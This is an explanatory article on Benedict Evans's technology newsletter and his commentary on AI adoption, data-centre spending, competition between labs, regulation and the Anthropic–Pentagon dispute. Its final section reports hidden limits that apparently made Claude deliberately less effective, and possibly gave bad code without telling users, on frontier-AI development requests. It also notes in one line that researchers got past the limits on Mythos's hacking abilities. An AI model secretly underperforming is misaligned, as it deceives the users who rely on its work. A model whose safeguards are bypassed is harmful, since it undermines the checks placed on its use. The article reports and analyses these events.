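# Benedict Evans's weekly newsletter as a record of AI commentary

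## What is the newsletter, and who reads it?

Benedict's Newsletter is a weekly email about the technology industry by the analyst Benedict Evans. He started it in 2013, when his main subject was mobile phones. AI has come to fill much of each issue since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. By Evans's count, close to 200,000 people now receive the newsletter, many of them in technology, finance and media. Its back issues therefore provide a week-by-week record of how one well-connected commentator explained the AI boom to a business audience.

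Evans read history at university and joined an investment bank during the dot-com bubble as an equity analyst covering telecoms companies. He then held strategy jobs at the phone company Orange and the broadcasters Channel 4 and NBC Universal, and also worked for a time as an independent analyst of the mobile industry. From 2014 to 2020 he was a partner at the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and he has been an independent analyst again since. These details come from Evans's own account on a McKinsey podcast, the Computer History Museum's *Benedict Evans* and the introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (2026).

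Besides the newsletter, Evans writes longer essays on his website, gives talks, consults, and makes a large slide presentation on the state of the industry. He made the presentation once a year until 2025, when he switched to twice a year because, as he told Stratechery, "stuff is changing so fast". People who cite "Benedict Evans" on AI often mean the slides or an essay, and may never have read the newsletter.

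### What an issue contains

Evans's issue of 27 July 2025 is a fair specimen. It was No. 602, counting forward from No. 598 four weeks earlier.

It opens with a News section of eight items, each under a short heading and most about a paragraph long with a link at the end. The lead item was the Trump administration's new plan for AI. Evans gave it two paragraphs, mostly on the political thinking behind it, and quoted none of its provisions. His additions are easier to see in the next item, on a *Financial Times* report that smugglers had got at least $1bn worth of Nvidia's AI chips into China despite US sanctions. Evans added in brackets that this left out the Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres that train models for Chinese customers. Further down, he contrasted the $500bn of data centres that OpenAI and the investor SoftBank had announced, $100bn of it "immediately", with the one small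 data centre they were building that year. Only one of the eight items, on Britain's age checks for adult websites, doesn't mention AI.

"The week in AI" is one of those eight headings, a catch-all for smaller stories. There were six in July, and most got a sentence or two. Evans reported that Amazon had bought the maker of a wearable device that listens to everything its owner says, without giving the company's name or the price. He wrote more about a leaked memo in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, decided to accept money from Gulf monarchies after earlier ruling it out on human rights grounds. Evans attributed the decision to a race for capital in which Amodei could not fall behind rivals willing to take the money. The last story was about an AI plan that JP Morgan's private bank was marketing to rich clients, which he filed under "things that feel bubbly".

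The Ideas section is for longer reading, such as think-tank reports and company blog posts. Evans linked five that week. He summarised a *Financial Times* investigation of whether AI was killing graduate jobs in one line, saying that such jobs were down, but probably not because of AI, yet. He described McKinsey's annual report on frontier technology without giving an opinion. In other weeks he is blunter. In the issue of 30 November 2025, he gave up on one recording after 25 minutes, recommended an interview with the entertainment executive Ari Emanuel ("He talks fast"), and complained that a bestselling book on AI seemed to rest a central argument on wrong figures for water use. In the issue of 23 November, he wrote that Gaia-X, a European scheme, set out to replace the big cloud companies "by publishing a lot of PDFs", recalling a presentation on it that he had seen almost six years before.

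Items in the newsletter's "Outside interests" section don't have to relate to business. In July the section was a single line on the death of the satirical songwriter Tom Lehrer. In the issue of 22 February 2026, it covered vintage mechanical calculators, a television chat show that the host and guests filmed standing in the Thames, and Hunter S. Thompson's red Chevrolet.

Evans's training as an analyst shows most clearly in the Data section. When the Pew Research Center found that about 34% of Americans had used ChatGPT at least once, he noted in brackets that Pew had no data on active use, meaning how often people use a product. When Pew published such data for American teenagers, he gave little more than one figure from the report in his issue of 14 December 2025, that about 30% used generative AI daily. (Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, code or video, mostly large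 language models, or LLMs.) A second Pew finding in July, that people click fewer links when Google shows them an AI summary, struck him as a truism. When he cited energy figures from the French AI company Mistral, he warned that Mistral might not be typical and that the technology behind the figures was changing. He gave no sample sizes, question wording or fieldwork dates in any of these items, so anyone who wants to judge the evidence has to follow the links.

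The issue ends with the column, a short signed essay. The July column, "Ten AI questions", is five or six hundred words long, and the February one is rather longer. Neither has links, and both rely on comparisons with earlier technologies. The column is usually new, though Evans reused an old one for the issue of 16 November 2025. It can also continue the previous week's column. In February, Evans followed a column on euphoria by asking what AI was doing to the software business.

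The February issue has the same parts in the same order as July's, so the format was stable over at least those seven months. Both read like the work of one person writing to a deadline. In July Evans misspelled Amodei's name and put the item on Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, under the heading "Project Starship?", which may be a slip or a joke.

### Two editions, and who pays for them

Evans sells a premium edition by subscription. It goes out on Sundays with the full column, and subscribers also get access to an archive of more than 600 issues.

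The free edition follows two days later. No. 598 of Benedict's Newsletter, dated 29 June 2025, shows how it differs. It opens with an advertisement, in that case for the AI search tool of the office-chat company Slack, followed by a "My work" section linking to Evans's recent essays and presentation, and then the news and links. It ends with only the opening paragraphs of the column, which that week was about junior staff at professional firms. Evans asked where the partners of the future will come from if AI does the work of the associates, and the free text breaks off a few words later. Premium readers got the rest, including a comparison with newspapers, which thought they were in journalism but were also, without noticing, in light manufacturing and trucking. The internet removed the protection that this side of the business had given them, and Evans expected AI to bring similar surprises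 elsewhere.

Sponsors are the other source of money. Evans's sponsorship page lists Nasdaq, Google, McKinsey, Notion and Atlassian among past sponsors. He also speaks to companies, and *Presentations* lists Alphabet, Amazon, AT&T, Nasdaq, Verizon and Vodafone among those of the last few years. He covers some of these companies all the time. He discusses Google and Amazon in both the July and February issues, without mentioning that they had been sponsors or had invited him to speak. Nothing in the two issues looks like a favour to a client, but a reader who sees only the issue would not know about the connection.

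### The readers

All the audience figures come from Evans himself, on pages meant to win subscribers and sponsors. On the sponsor page he claims close to 200,000 weekly subscribers, a 50% open rate and a click rate of 5 to 6%. He says senior people read him at Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Bain, McKinsey and Goldman Sachs, and at unnamed financial institutions and government bodies. He also counts over 600 founders and chief executives and over 700 vice-presidents and team leaders among his readers.

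Half of the newsletter's 200,000 subscribers, or 100,000 people, open a given issue, which is a large audience for a specialist publication. A sponsor typically gets 2,000 to 3,000 clicks, or 1 to 1.5% of the list. Evans can count about 1,300 founders, executives and vice-presidents, well under 1% of subscribers, so the claim of a senior audience rests on this small group and a handful of famous employers. He doesn't say what the other 99% do for a living or how many of them pay.

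Evans gives the subscriber total as a round number and updates it now and then. An older version of his newsletter page listed "over 50,000 subscribers" and called the email "my notebook for the week". When McKinsey's interviewer suggested a figure of over 170,000, Evans answered "Something like that, yeah." His presentations page, which he updated in November 2026, still has "over 150,000" in one box and "close to 200,000" in another.

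In Benedict's Newsletter No. 607 (31 August 2025), Evans invited readers to fill in a survey on how much they used the big general-purpose chatbots and what they used them for.

### How others use his work

The newsletter page carries testimonials from people including Steven Sinofsky, a former colleague of Evans at a16z who once ran Microsoft's Windows division, and the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling. Sterling's endorsement is ambivalent, which is odd for a sales page but may make it more believable. Evans uses these testimonials to sell subscriptions, so they are weak evidence of what readers in general think.

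Ben Thompson's praise counts for more, since he writes Stratechery, a technology strategy newsletter that competes for the same readers. Thompson interviewed Evans in 2024, in 2025 and on 5 February 2026, called him an inspiration for starting Stratechery, and advised readers to subscribe to him. The 2026 interview, which links to Evans's essays and slides, also shows where a column can come from. Asked whether software was dead, Evans wondered whether an LLM might become one more option for an office worker with a problem to solve, alongside the company's central system, a specialised program and an Excel sheet. "Do you improvise software or do you institutionalize it?" he asked. Seventeen days later, his February column ended its argument with the same distinction, better organised and without the hesitations.

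Simon Willison, a developer who writes a widely read blog on LLMs, has quoted Evans five times since 2019. In *5 posts tagged "benedict-evans"*, he credits two of the quotations to named essays, "Are better models better?" and "How will OpenAI compete?", and the other three only to Evans by name. He attributes none of the five to the newsletter. The essays and the newsletter aren't fully separate, though, because Evans uses the newsletter to send readers to his essays. Benedict's Newsletter of 1 March 2026 lists "How will OpenAI compete?" first under "My work".

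Investors and people who write for them mostly share the presentation. Evans gave the November 2026 presentation, "AI Questions", at the Slush conference in Helsinki. Rike and Buchanan (2026) made it their report to read in the week that Anthropic's shares began trading, in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, a newsletter about the returns on AI spending. A year earlier, a member of CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, posted a link to the autumn 2025 slides with a list of takeaways, under the title *Benedict Evans's (former a16z partner) Autumn update on AI* (2025). Mosaic Ventures, a London venture firm that Evans joined after a16z, hosts his *AI eats the world* on its site, and the fund manager Coronation has a speaker page, *Benedict Evans*, for a talk of the same name. Outside finance, Business of Software's *AI Eats the World* (2025) recommended the slides to software companies as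 an "informed and non-hyperbolic view".

His arguments also circulate in Chinese. Huxiu's *AI 经济学八条* (2026), "Eight points on the economics of AI", is a repost of a WeChat article that summarizes his views in eight short lessons without naming the work they come from. They probably come from the May 2026 presentation, Evans's *AI eats the world* (2026), because the first two lessons, on model makers ending up like phone networks and on subscription prices that don't cover costs, closely resemble slides in it. In Taiwan, the headline of TechNews' *模型已商品化，算力不再是萬靈丹* (2026) features his view that models have become commodities, products that buyers can easily swap for a rival's. Like the CFA UK member, TechNews introduced him as a former a16z partner, six years after he left.

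None of these investors and journalists cites a dated issue of the newsletter or measures whether it has changed an investment decision. The case for its influence in finance rests on where Evans has worked and on the demand for his slides and talks. People in the business clearly pay attention to Evans, but it is unknown whether the weekly email has affected any investments.

### Which issues are open to read

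Premium subscribers can read the whole archive, but the record is incomplete for everyone else. Evans's site has pages for at least eleven issues in the premium version: 29 June, 27 July, 31 August, 9, 16, 23 and 30 November, and 7 and 14 December 2025, and 22 February and 12 July 2026.

Copies of the free edition on a Blogspot site add five more issues from early 2026: No. 626 of 18 January, No. 628 of 1 February, No. 630 of 15 February, No. 632 of 1 March and No. 638 of 12 April. The free edition has only the start of each column. The issue numbers confirm that Evans publishes regularly, with one Sunday missed in the twenty weeks between No. 607 and No. 626.

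That makes sixteen issues out of more than 600, and the earliest appeared two and a half years after ChatGPT came out. For the period before June 2025, a reader without a subscription can read Evans's essays and his presentations, which he offers for download in an almost unbroken series back to 2013.

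## What does it say about AI adoption, spending and competition between labs?

In almost every open issue, Evans discusses how many people really use AI, whether the spending on it makes sense, and whether any frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) can stay ahead. His answers changed little between summer 2025 and July 2026. He thought people used AI less than the headlines suggested, that the spending felt like a bubble but still ran behind demand, and that no lab had a lasting lead. By autumn 2026 his view of adoption was becoming outdated. His views on spending and competition were holding up, though the hardest test of each was still to come.

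### Adoption

In July 2025 Evans remarked that Pew had no data on active use of ChatGPT. Five weeks later he expanded the point into a full column, "AI metrics", which closes his issue of 31 August 2025. He went through the available numbers and found fault with nearly all of them. OpenAI had just announced 700 million weekly users. Evans called that "a weird number", because someone who understands ChatGPT, has an account and can think of a reason to open it only once or twice a week is "not really a user at all". Google and Microsoft were publishing counts of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes. He compared this to YouTube publishing the number of bits it sends, which can go up because more people are watching or because the same people have switched to high definition.

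Evans was harshest on surveys that ask whether people have "ever used" generative AI, calling them "professional malpractice". In his issue of 18 January 2026, he similarly complained that a yes to the US Census Bureau's question about whether a company "uses" AI could mean anything from rebuilding the company to the chief executive having a ChatGPT account. In August he estimated that 10 to 15% of people used AI daily. He gave no source, but the same issue links to two surveys of daily use at work in the US, an academic one at about 15% and Gallup's at 8%.

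Daily use is a demanding standard, since many people depend on a banking app that they open only once a week. Measuring daily use suits the question Evans cares about most, whether everyone will use the chatbot itself for everything, but it undercounts people who use AI occasionally and get a lot out of it.

Evans also surveyed his readers. About 79% of those who answered used AI daily, and nearly 48% said that it let them do work they could not have done on their own. In his issue of 7 September 2025, he noted that most respondents used several chatbots, whereas in the wider market ChatGPT seemed to have ten times as many users as any rival. Most worked at a desktop computer, a quarter had only the free versions, and few talked to a chatbot aloud. Evans warned that his audience was "very self-selected". He guessed that even in tech and professional services, daily use was only about double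 the national rate, or 20 to 30%. Subscribers who like chatbots are also more likely to answer a survey about them, so the 79% is probably too high even for his own readers.

By January 2026 ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users, but Evans wrote that only 5% of them paid and 80% sent fewer than three messages a day. He described this usage as "a mile wide and an inch deep" and concluded that people could easily move to another product. In his issue of 14 June 2026, he wrote that most consumers who already used AI did so weekly or monthly, not daily, again without citing a source.

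Evans is just as wary of data on what companies buy, though he keeps printing it. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, publishes figures on its customers' AI spending. In his issue of 15 February 2026, Evans suspected "a pretty skewed sample" behind Ramp's finding that Anthropic was surging while OpenAI stayed flat. When OpenAI objected in March that relying on Ramp's data was like judging the world lemon market from a child's lemonade stand, Evans (2026) wrote that he had asked the same question himself. In May he reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in Ramp's data, adding only the qualifier "amongst its customer base". A skewed sample can still show a trend if the skew stays constant over time, so the direction of Ramp's figures deserves more trust than the market shares.

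Evans had similar doubts about OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. In his issue of 12 July 2026, he cited its figure that the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen made up 25% of usage, but called the sample "so skewed" that he was generally reluctant to mention it. A developer who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't appear in OpenRouter's data.

The June claim about weekly and monthly users did not hold up very well. The research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos found that the share of American adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August (Edelman, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*). The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* covers nine countries. Across six countries, the institute found that daily use rose from 16% to 28% in a year and weekly use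 from 34% to 51%, according to a *Washington Post* article quoted by The Overspill, a blog of links.

On those figures, daily users were a little under half of weekly users in 2025 and about 55% in 2026. Evans was also counting people who use AI only monthly, so he could still be right if they make up more than about 5% of the population, but his claim was safe in 2025 and a close call in 2026. By contrast, TechRadar's *Has the AI novelty worn off?* reports that heavy daily use fell by 31% over the past year among 1,008 people surveyed by its parent company, some of whom cited privacy or a fear of dependence. Two other surveys show a steep rise, so this one looks like the outlier.

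OpenAI's weekly user count doesn't show how often people use ChatGPT. In *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), the company reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September, but someone who opens ChatGPT on one day of the week counts the same as someone who opens it on all seven. The average number of daily users could therefore be anywhere from about 170 million, if everyone came one day a week, to 1.2 billion, if everyone came every day. Growth in the weekly count may also come mostly from new users who seldom return.

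Even at 19%, four in five American adults were not using AI on most days. In "Most people aren't tool-builders", his column of 12 July 2026, Evans suggests why a general-purpose tool spreads more slowly than its fans expect. He starts with an idea from Silicon Valley that was fashionable a decade ago: software companies could skip the IT department and sell straight to workers, who would then create the demand. This worked for a few companies, such as Slack and Notion, but most ran into obstacles that he thinks apply to generative AI "in exactly the same way".

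One obstacle is that people don't see the problem. Much office software solves a problem its users didn't know they had, and showing them the problem is half the job of selling it. Another is that seeing a problem doesn't make someone good at designing the solution. An excellent lawyer is probably the wrong person to design legal software, and learning to code wouldn't help much, because the missing skill is working out what the tool should do. Finally, a worker who has both the idea and the skill usually lacks the authority. The process may involve thousands of colleagues, regulated data and protected systems, and somebody has to maintain the tool, audit it and persuade everyone to use it. Evans's example is frame.io, a platform for professional video projects. A project might have half a dozen video specialists and 50 people in four companies who need to watch and comment, and before frame.io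 they got by with shared links, spreadsheets and emails. Any of the 50 might have wanted something better, but hardly any could have got the others to switch.

Evans then raises the counterargument that departments of 50 or 100 people run on a huge Excel file built by someone who left years ago, and that a big company has several thousand applications, some of which are really spreadsheets. He accepts that AI will change which tools people improvise and which ones companies buy. But he replies that the hard part is knowing that a tool should exist, and that cheaper code doesn't help with that.

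The counter-argument is stronger than he allows, because a department with an Excel file needed only one person to build it. AI could therefore produce a great many home-made tools even if most people aren't tool-builders. The same issue has evidence for both sides. Starbucks was reportedly replacing Microsoft and IBM products with software it had built using AI, while open-source projects were struggling with large numbers of AI-written contributions, many of them misguided. The column is also about building things at work, and asking ChatGPT a question doesn't require building anything. It therefore explains slow change inside companies better than it explains why someone at home opens ChatGPT twice a week.

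### Spending

Evans's December 2023 presentation put capex (capital expenditure, here mostly on data centres and chips) at about $100bn. In February 2026, he wrote that "the big four platform companies" had announced $650bn for the year. By October, Amazon planned to spend about $220bn in 2026, Alphabet up to $205bn, Microsoft about $170bn and Meta up to $145bn, according to *Fortune*'s *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Those four plans total up to $740bn, about 14% more than the February figure. The $828bn in the headline is a different total.

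The 2023 figure may not cover the same four companies, so the more than sevenfold increase is only approximate. A larger figure from October, in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026), isn't comparable with the others because it adds Oracle and counts future commitments, including leases of up to 30 years.

Evans is most useful on the gap between what companies announce and what they build. He covered the slow start of OpenAI's Stargate project in July 2025 and followed the company's search for computing power over the next year. In Benedict's Newsletter No. 609 (14 September 2025), he reported that OpenAI had signed a five-year, $300bn deal with Oracle, whose market value jumped by $230bn. "Is this 1997 bubbly or 1999 bubbly?" he asked, meaning years before the dotcom crash or just before it. In June 2026 he described OpenAI as "trying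 again, again", this time with a possible $10bn leasing deal. Two weeks later OpenAI unveiled its own AI chip, and Evans pointed out in his 28 June 2026 issue that the company didn't yet have any data centres to put it in.

In February he gave readers a rule of thumb for checking such plans, which was that each gigawatt of capacity costs $30bn to $50bn. Anthropic was considering commitments for at least 10 gigawatts, which would cost $300bn to $500bn or more, and it had just raised $30bn. Evans concluded that it would have to raise more money from investors. It did, and in November it held what Rike and Buchanan call the largest IPO on record.

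Evans generally resists the comparison many commentators make between AI spending and the dotcom boom, when telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed. He wrote on 14 June 2026 that the telecoms companies built ahead of demand, whereas the AI companies are trying to catch up with it. His autumn 2025 slides, which Business of Software hosts, quote Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, saying that it had been "almost impossible to build capacity fast enough" since ChatGPT launched. In July 2026 the head of the memory maker SK Hynix expected demand to exceed supply until 2030, although his company has a commercial interest in that forecast.

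Evans does accept the part of the comparison about how the fibre shortage turned into a glut. Companies broke capacity into interchangeable pieces and traded them at every level, from the ducts in the ground to the data traffic, and price discipline collapsed. He brought this up because Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan were reportedly working on a way to trade computing power. Two weeks later he linked to a report that SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI lab xAI, was renting its data centres to competitors because so few people wanted its Grok model. SpaceX was only one company with spare capacity in a market otherwise short of it, but renting out spare capacity is how a trading market starts.

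Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, reported results in November 2026 that support Evans's view so far. Its data-centre revenue for the quarter was $107.6bn, up 110% in a year, and Rike and Buchanan report that it raised its growth forecast for the next financial year from 70% to 75%. The results showed no sign of a glut. But Nvidia sells to the companies that build data centres, so its sales show how much they are building, which may be more than their own customers will pay for. Fibre makers also had very strong sales in 1999, during the dotcom bubble. In February, Evans noted that the share price of Corning, which sold fibre in that bubble, had spiked again now that it sells fibre to AI data centres.

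Some of the demand also depends on Nvidia's own money. In his issue of 17 May 2026, Evans counts over $40bn in stakes that Nvidia had taken in other companies that year, which he says one could call "vendor financing" or "circular investing". The Next Web reports that the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they are spending more than their businesses bring in. Evans had warned in his issue of 28 September 2025 that leverage tends to unwind painfully when things go badly.

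He won't say when that might happen. The closest he comes is a line in the February column, "if we're not in a bubble now, we will be", which would be hard to disprove.

### Labs

If supply catches up with demand, Evans expects the labs' prices to fall. He explains why in "A foundational model thesis" (17 May 2026), a column that expands on a slide from his spring 2026 presentation.

Evans considers the chatbot a bad interface, or at best a very limited one. The menus and buttons of ordinary software contain a lot of knowledge about how a job is done, while users facing an empty text box have to work it all out themselves. So most people will need dedicated apps. The labs can't make thousands of those, any more than Microsoft could write every Windows program, and Anthropic's packages for law or finance remind him of the templates that come with Excel. Other companies will therefore build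 the apps on top of the models.

Evans doesn't think a lab could control those companies the way Microsoft once controlled Windows developers. Developers had to write for Windows because the users were there, and users had to buy Windows because it had the programs. But someone who buys legal software doesn't care whether it runs on Claude or Gemini. Once the shortage of computing power ends, he expects three to six companies to be selling much the same thing, and he can't see why one of them wouldn't sell its spare capacity at cost and force the others to follow. He compares this future to the mobile phone industry, which has revenue of more than a trillion dollars, capex of $200bn a year and the returns of a utility.

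The last step is the weakest, because a market with three sellers doesn't have to end in a price war. Evans's own comparison with advanced chips suggests why. In his issue of 22 March 2026, he wrote that something can be a commodity and still be very hard to make, as with these chips, where the number of leading companies shrank with each generation. TSMC, which became the leader, earns high margins. The thesis is also hard to test for now, since Evans applies it only to a balanced market, which didn't exist in 2026. But buyers were starting to behave as he predicted. In July, Microsoft was reportedly replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own in parts of Excel and Outlook.

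By 21 September 2025, Evans was saying that if the models are alike, the company that can put one in front of the most people should win. He called models "largely commodities" for casual users, though not for enthusiasts. He made the argument at greater length in the January column, where he wrote that Google can add Gemini to email and search, Meta can use what people have already looked at on Instagram, and OpenAI has to persuade people to come to it. When Apple showed a working AI version of its assistant Siri in June, Evans thought it was two years late but probably good enough, because it was the default on the phone and already had the owner's personal data. He wrote that ChatGPT "might be Netscape", the early web browser that lost to the one Microsoft bundled with Windows.

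That hadn't happened by autumn. OpenAI reported over 900 million weekly users in the spring and 1.2 billion in September, so it was still growing quickly without its own phone or search engine. However, Apple's new Siri was still being tested in June, and Netscape also kept gaining users for a while after Microsoft launched a rival browser.

Evans claims that no AI lab stays ahead for long. On 12 July 2026 he wrote that Anthropic's Fable model had led for a couple of weeks before OpenAI caught up. He said the top labs had been overtaking each other every month or two since early 2025, with "no clear path" to a lasting lead. xAI and Meta had fallen behind and then nearly caught up, which made him wonder what barrier to entry there was apart from money.

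He had given part of an answer in March, when he noted that Microsoft and Amazon, two of the richest companies in the world, had failed to get into the leading group. Money isn't always enough, but it is clearly necessary. Even DeepSeek, briefly famous as the cheap option, had to raise $7.5bn in June to keep competing.

November 2026 followed Evans's pattern closely. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and scored 174 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, beating the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Top scores had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the lead was worth roughly four months of progress. Eight days later Epoch AI reported, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), that OpenAI's new model had roughly tied it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, put OpenAI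 level with Anthropic on that index and three points behind on another.

But Epoch AI also gave both models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Fable 5.2. Two models with the same benchmark score can differ a good deal in a demanding job. This fits the exception Evans makes for developers and heavy users, and the exception matters more than he suggests because those customers spend the most on tokens.

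A finding about Anthropic's research is a bigger threat to his view. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluator METR, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) ranked the report among the week's three big stories. If the best model is also the best research assistant, a lab that gets ahead can use its lead to get further ahead, and a rival may no longer be able to catch up by hiring people and buying chips. Faster progress also makes the same delay matter more, because at double the pace a lab that is four months behind is twice as far behind in capability.

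But a lead lasts only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals do. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, and OpenAI's quick reply in November suggests that it was moving fast too. There could be a gap that public benchmarks don't show, since labs don't release everything they have. In June, for example, Anthropic gave only limited access to Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking skills. Evans wrote in his column of 14 June 2026 that his view of models as commodities "might all be wrong", partly because nobody knows how much better they will get.

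## How does it treat regulation and AI safety?

Evans distrusts most attempts to control AI. In issues from July 2025 to July 2026, he argued that regulators either guess at harms or act too late, and he joked about people who think AI could end in catastrophe. He made an exception for hacking. From April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model that was unusually good at breaking into computers, he accepted that governments had a real problem.

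### Washington and Brussels

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, following a January executive order, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60*. In passages that the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, officials wrote that private companies "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" and that Joe Biden's executive order on AI had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

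Four days later, Evans described the plan as a swing away from Biden's policy. He wrote that Biden's officials thought Washington had "missed" social media, so they tried to take charge of AI early and control "a long list of vague and speculative 'harms'". In his view, this made them hostile to open source and startups, and handed AI to the big tech companies. He added that the EU's AI Act had "much the same premises and consequences".

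The change of direction is a fact, but the rest is opinion. Evans gave no example of a speculative harm or a startup hurt by the rules. Some harms from AI were real by 12 April 2026, when Evans linked to an FBI estimate that online scams had cost Americans $21bn in a year, with crypto "and now AI at the forefront".

Evans's point about big companies is doubtful too. Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* notes that relief from state AI laws was one of the main requests in OpenAI's submission to the White House, so the largest AI startup wanted much the same thing as the administration. Stella (2025), in *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, a statement from the advocacy group Public Knowledge, complained that the administration was giving tech companies free rein and ignoring competition. The EU's AI Act also exempts open models from some of its paperwork,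 unless they are powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". Evans's point is more plausible if he means the cost of compliance, which a company with a big legal department can absorb more easily than a startup can.

Evans also has a connection to the people who shaped the plan. He wrote that Trump's advisers came from Silicon Valley startups and venture capital firms, but didn't mention that one of them, Sriram Krishnan, had been a partner at Evans's old firm, Andreessen Horowitz. He mentioned this a year later, on 5 July 2026, and noted that Krishnan had joined after Evans left. On 15 February 2026, Evans linked to a Bloomberg article on the firm's influence over Trump's tech policy. He wrote, "I mostly agree with Ben and Marc on AI and crypto policy", referring to the firm's founders, Ben Horowitz and Marc Andreessen, but declined to say more. His agreement doesn't extend to Trump, whom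 he often attacks.

In June 2026 Evans was harsher about the EU. Apple had just announced that it would withhold its new Siri there because of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest platforms. The DMA would require Apple to give rival assistants the same access to the phone as Siri. According to Apple, whose account Evans passed on, the company offered to build a security layer between the phone and rival assistants, which would take 18 months, and asked whether the EU would approve it. Apple said the EU told it to build the layer first and wait for a decision.

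Evans called this "Apple's story", but he had heard similar ones from people at many large tech companies, and he found it very hard to see the EU's approach as a good-faith attempt to regulate. His sources all work for the kind of company that the law restricts. *Who holds the key?*, a Substack post on the dispute, quotes the European Commission's reply that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", which Evans left out. He also gave the impression that Europeans would get nothing, but according to the post, Apple was keeping the new Siri off European iPhones while still offering it on the Mac, the Apple Watch and the Vision Pro headset.

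The *Washington Post*'s editorial board supported him, calling the Commission's reply "technically true and wholly beside the point" in a passage that Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2026) reproduces. The board argued that Apple would have to open users' messages, files and chat history to rivals from launch day.

But Evans's own reasons for expecting Siri to do well are a good argument for the rule. If being the default matters that much, a better assistant could lose because Apple controls the phone, which is the problem the DMA is meant to solve. The complaint about advance approval is still reasonable, since a company could fairly want an answer before doing 18 months of work.

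Evans's most thoughtful comment on regulation came on 5 July 2026, after Google lost its last appeal against a €4.1bn EU fine from 2018 over Android. He wrote that technology moves faster than due process, so regulators can either act early, when they have to speculate, or wait until everything is clear, when it is too late. This argument is stronger than the one he made in July 2025 and partly undercuts it, because if waiting for proof means acting too late, acting on a "speculative" harm may sometimes be sensible.

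### The Pentagon

Anthropic's contract with the US military ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The company thought its technology wasn't yet reliable enough for such weapons. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to list Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", which would stop defence contractors from using its models.

On 22 February Evans wrote that a terrible person might have a point. He argued that no government can give a supplier a veto on policy, and that no responsible army would send soldiers into the field with a system that its supplier might switch off. In Benedict's Newsletter of 1 March, he asked whether chief executives who answer only to their shareholders should decide what the US military can do. He also doubted that Hegseth had the legal powers he was threatening to use. In the 8 March issue he linked to both sides, and added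 that armies have used "autonomous systems" to kill people since the 1950s, knowing that nothing they use is completely reliable.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* defends the company, arguing that Anthropic is within its rights to follow its conscience and that if the government wants to force it to help, it can use the Defense Production Act and accept the bad publicity. A company that refuses to sell something isn't vetoing a policy as long as the buyer can go elsewhere. Evans's answer was that only two or three companies could supply this technology. That explains why the government was so keen to get its way, but it doesn't show that punishing Anthropic was lawful.

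The courts have since disagreed about that. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for its speech. In September, an appeals court upheld another designation 2–1, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, which is close to what Evans argued in February.

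### Hacking and the export ban

Anthropic's Mythos model changed how Evans wrote about danger. In his issue of 12 April 2026, he explained that it could find many weak spots in a complex system and chain them together to break in. It had already found flaws in widely used software, one of them 27 years old. Anthropic kept it from the public and let other big tech companies use it to fix their systems. Evans often compares AI to interns, and he described Mythos as a single intern who can check everything at once and remember all of it. He thought Anthropic had a record of "apocalyptic and somewhat questionable statements", but noted that security specialists took its claims about Mythos much more seriously.

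By 17 May Evans was less sure of Anthropic's motives. OpenAI had announced a similar product, Daybreak, which it would sell to approved clients. Evans asked whether Mythos was really too dangerous to release or whether Anthropic was short of computing power. The question was fair, since he had reported complaints about Anthropic's capacity in April. But he had no direct evidence that a shortage was the reason for holding Mythos back, and both explanations could be true.

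In June Anthropic released new versions of its models, and Evans quoted the release notes in his issue of 14 June. The company had added measures, hidden from users, to "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM development". Evans inferred that Claude might deliberately give programmers bad code without telling them, and that the limits could affect many people, since lots of developers now build their own AI systems. He wrote of a "fundamental breach of trust". After an outcry, Anthropic agreed to tell users when the limits applied.

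Evans didn't give Anthropic's reasons. A lab that worries about AI speeding up AI research has a safety reason to limit help with that research. METR found in November that AI was probably already speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the worry look sensible. Anthropic also has a commercial reason, because many of the people affected work for its rivals. Hidden limits are harder to get around, but a programmer who can't tell sabotage from an ordinary mistake can't trust any of the code. Anthropic was right to give up the secrecy, though by Evans's account it kept the limits.

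Later that week, the US government put export controls on the new models. The order also barred foreign employees inside the US from using them, including some of Anthropic's founders, and the company took the models down. Evans wrote that the government appeared to have acted because researchers at Amazon had got past the limits on Mythos's hacking skills. A week later, Stratechery was still saying that nobody entirely knew what had happened. Evans compared the ban to old US controls on exporting Macs and web encryption, and expected it to push foreign companies towards open models. His next issue, on 21 June, had no item on the ban.

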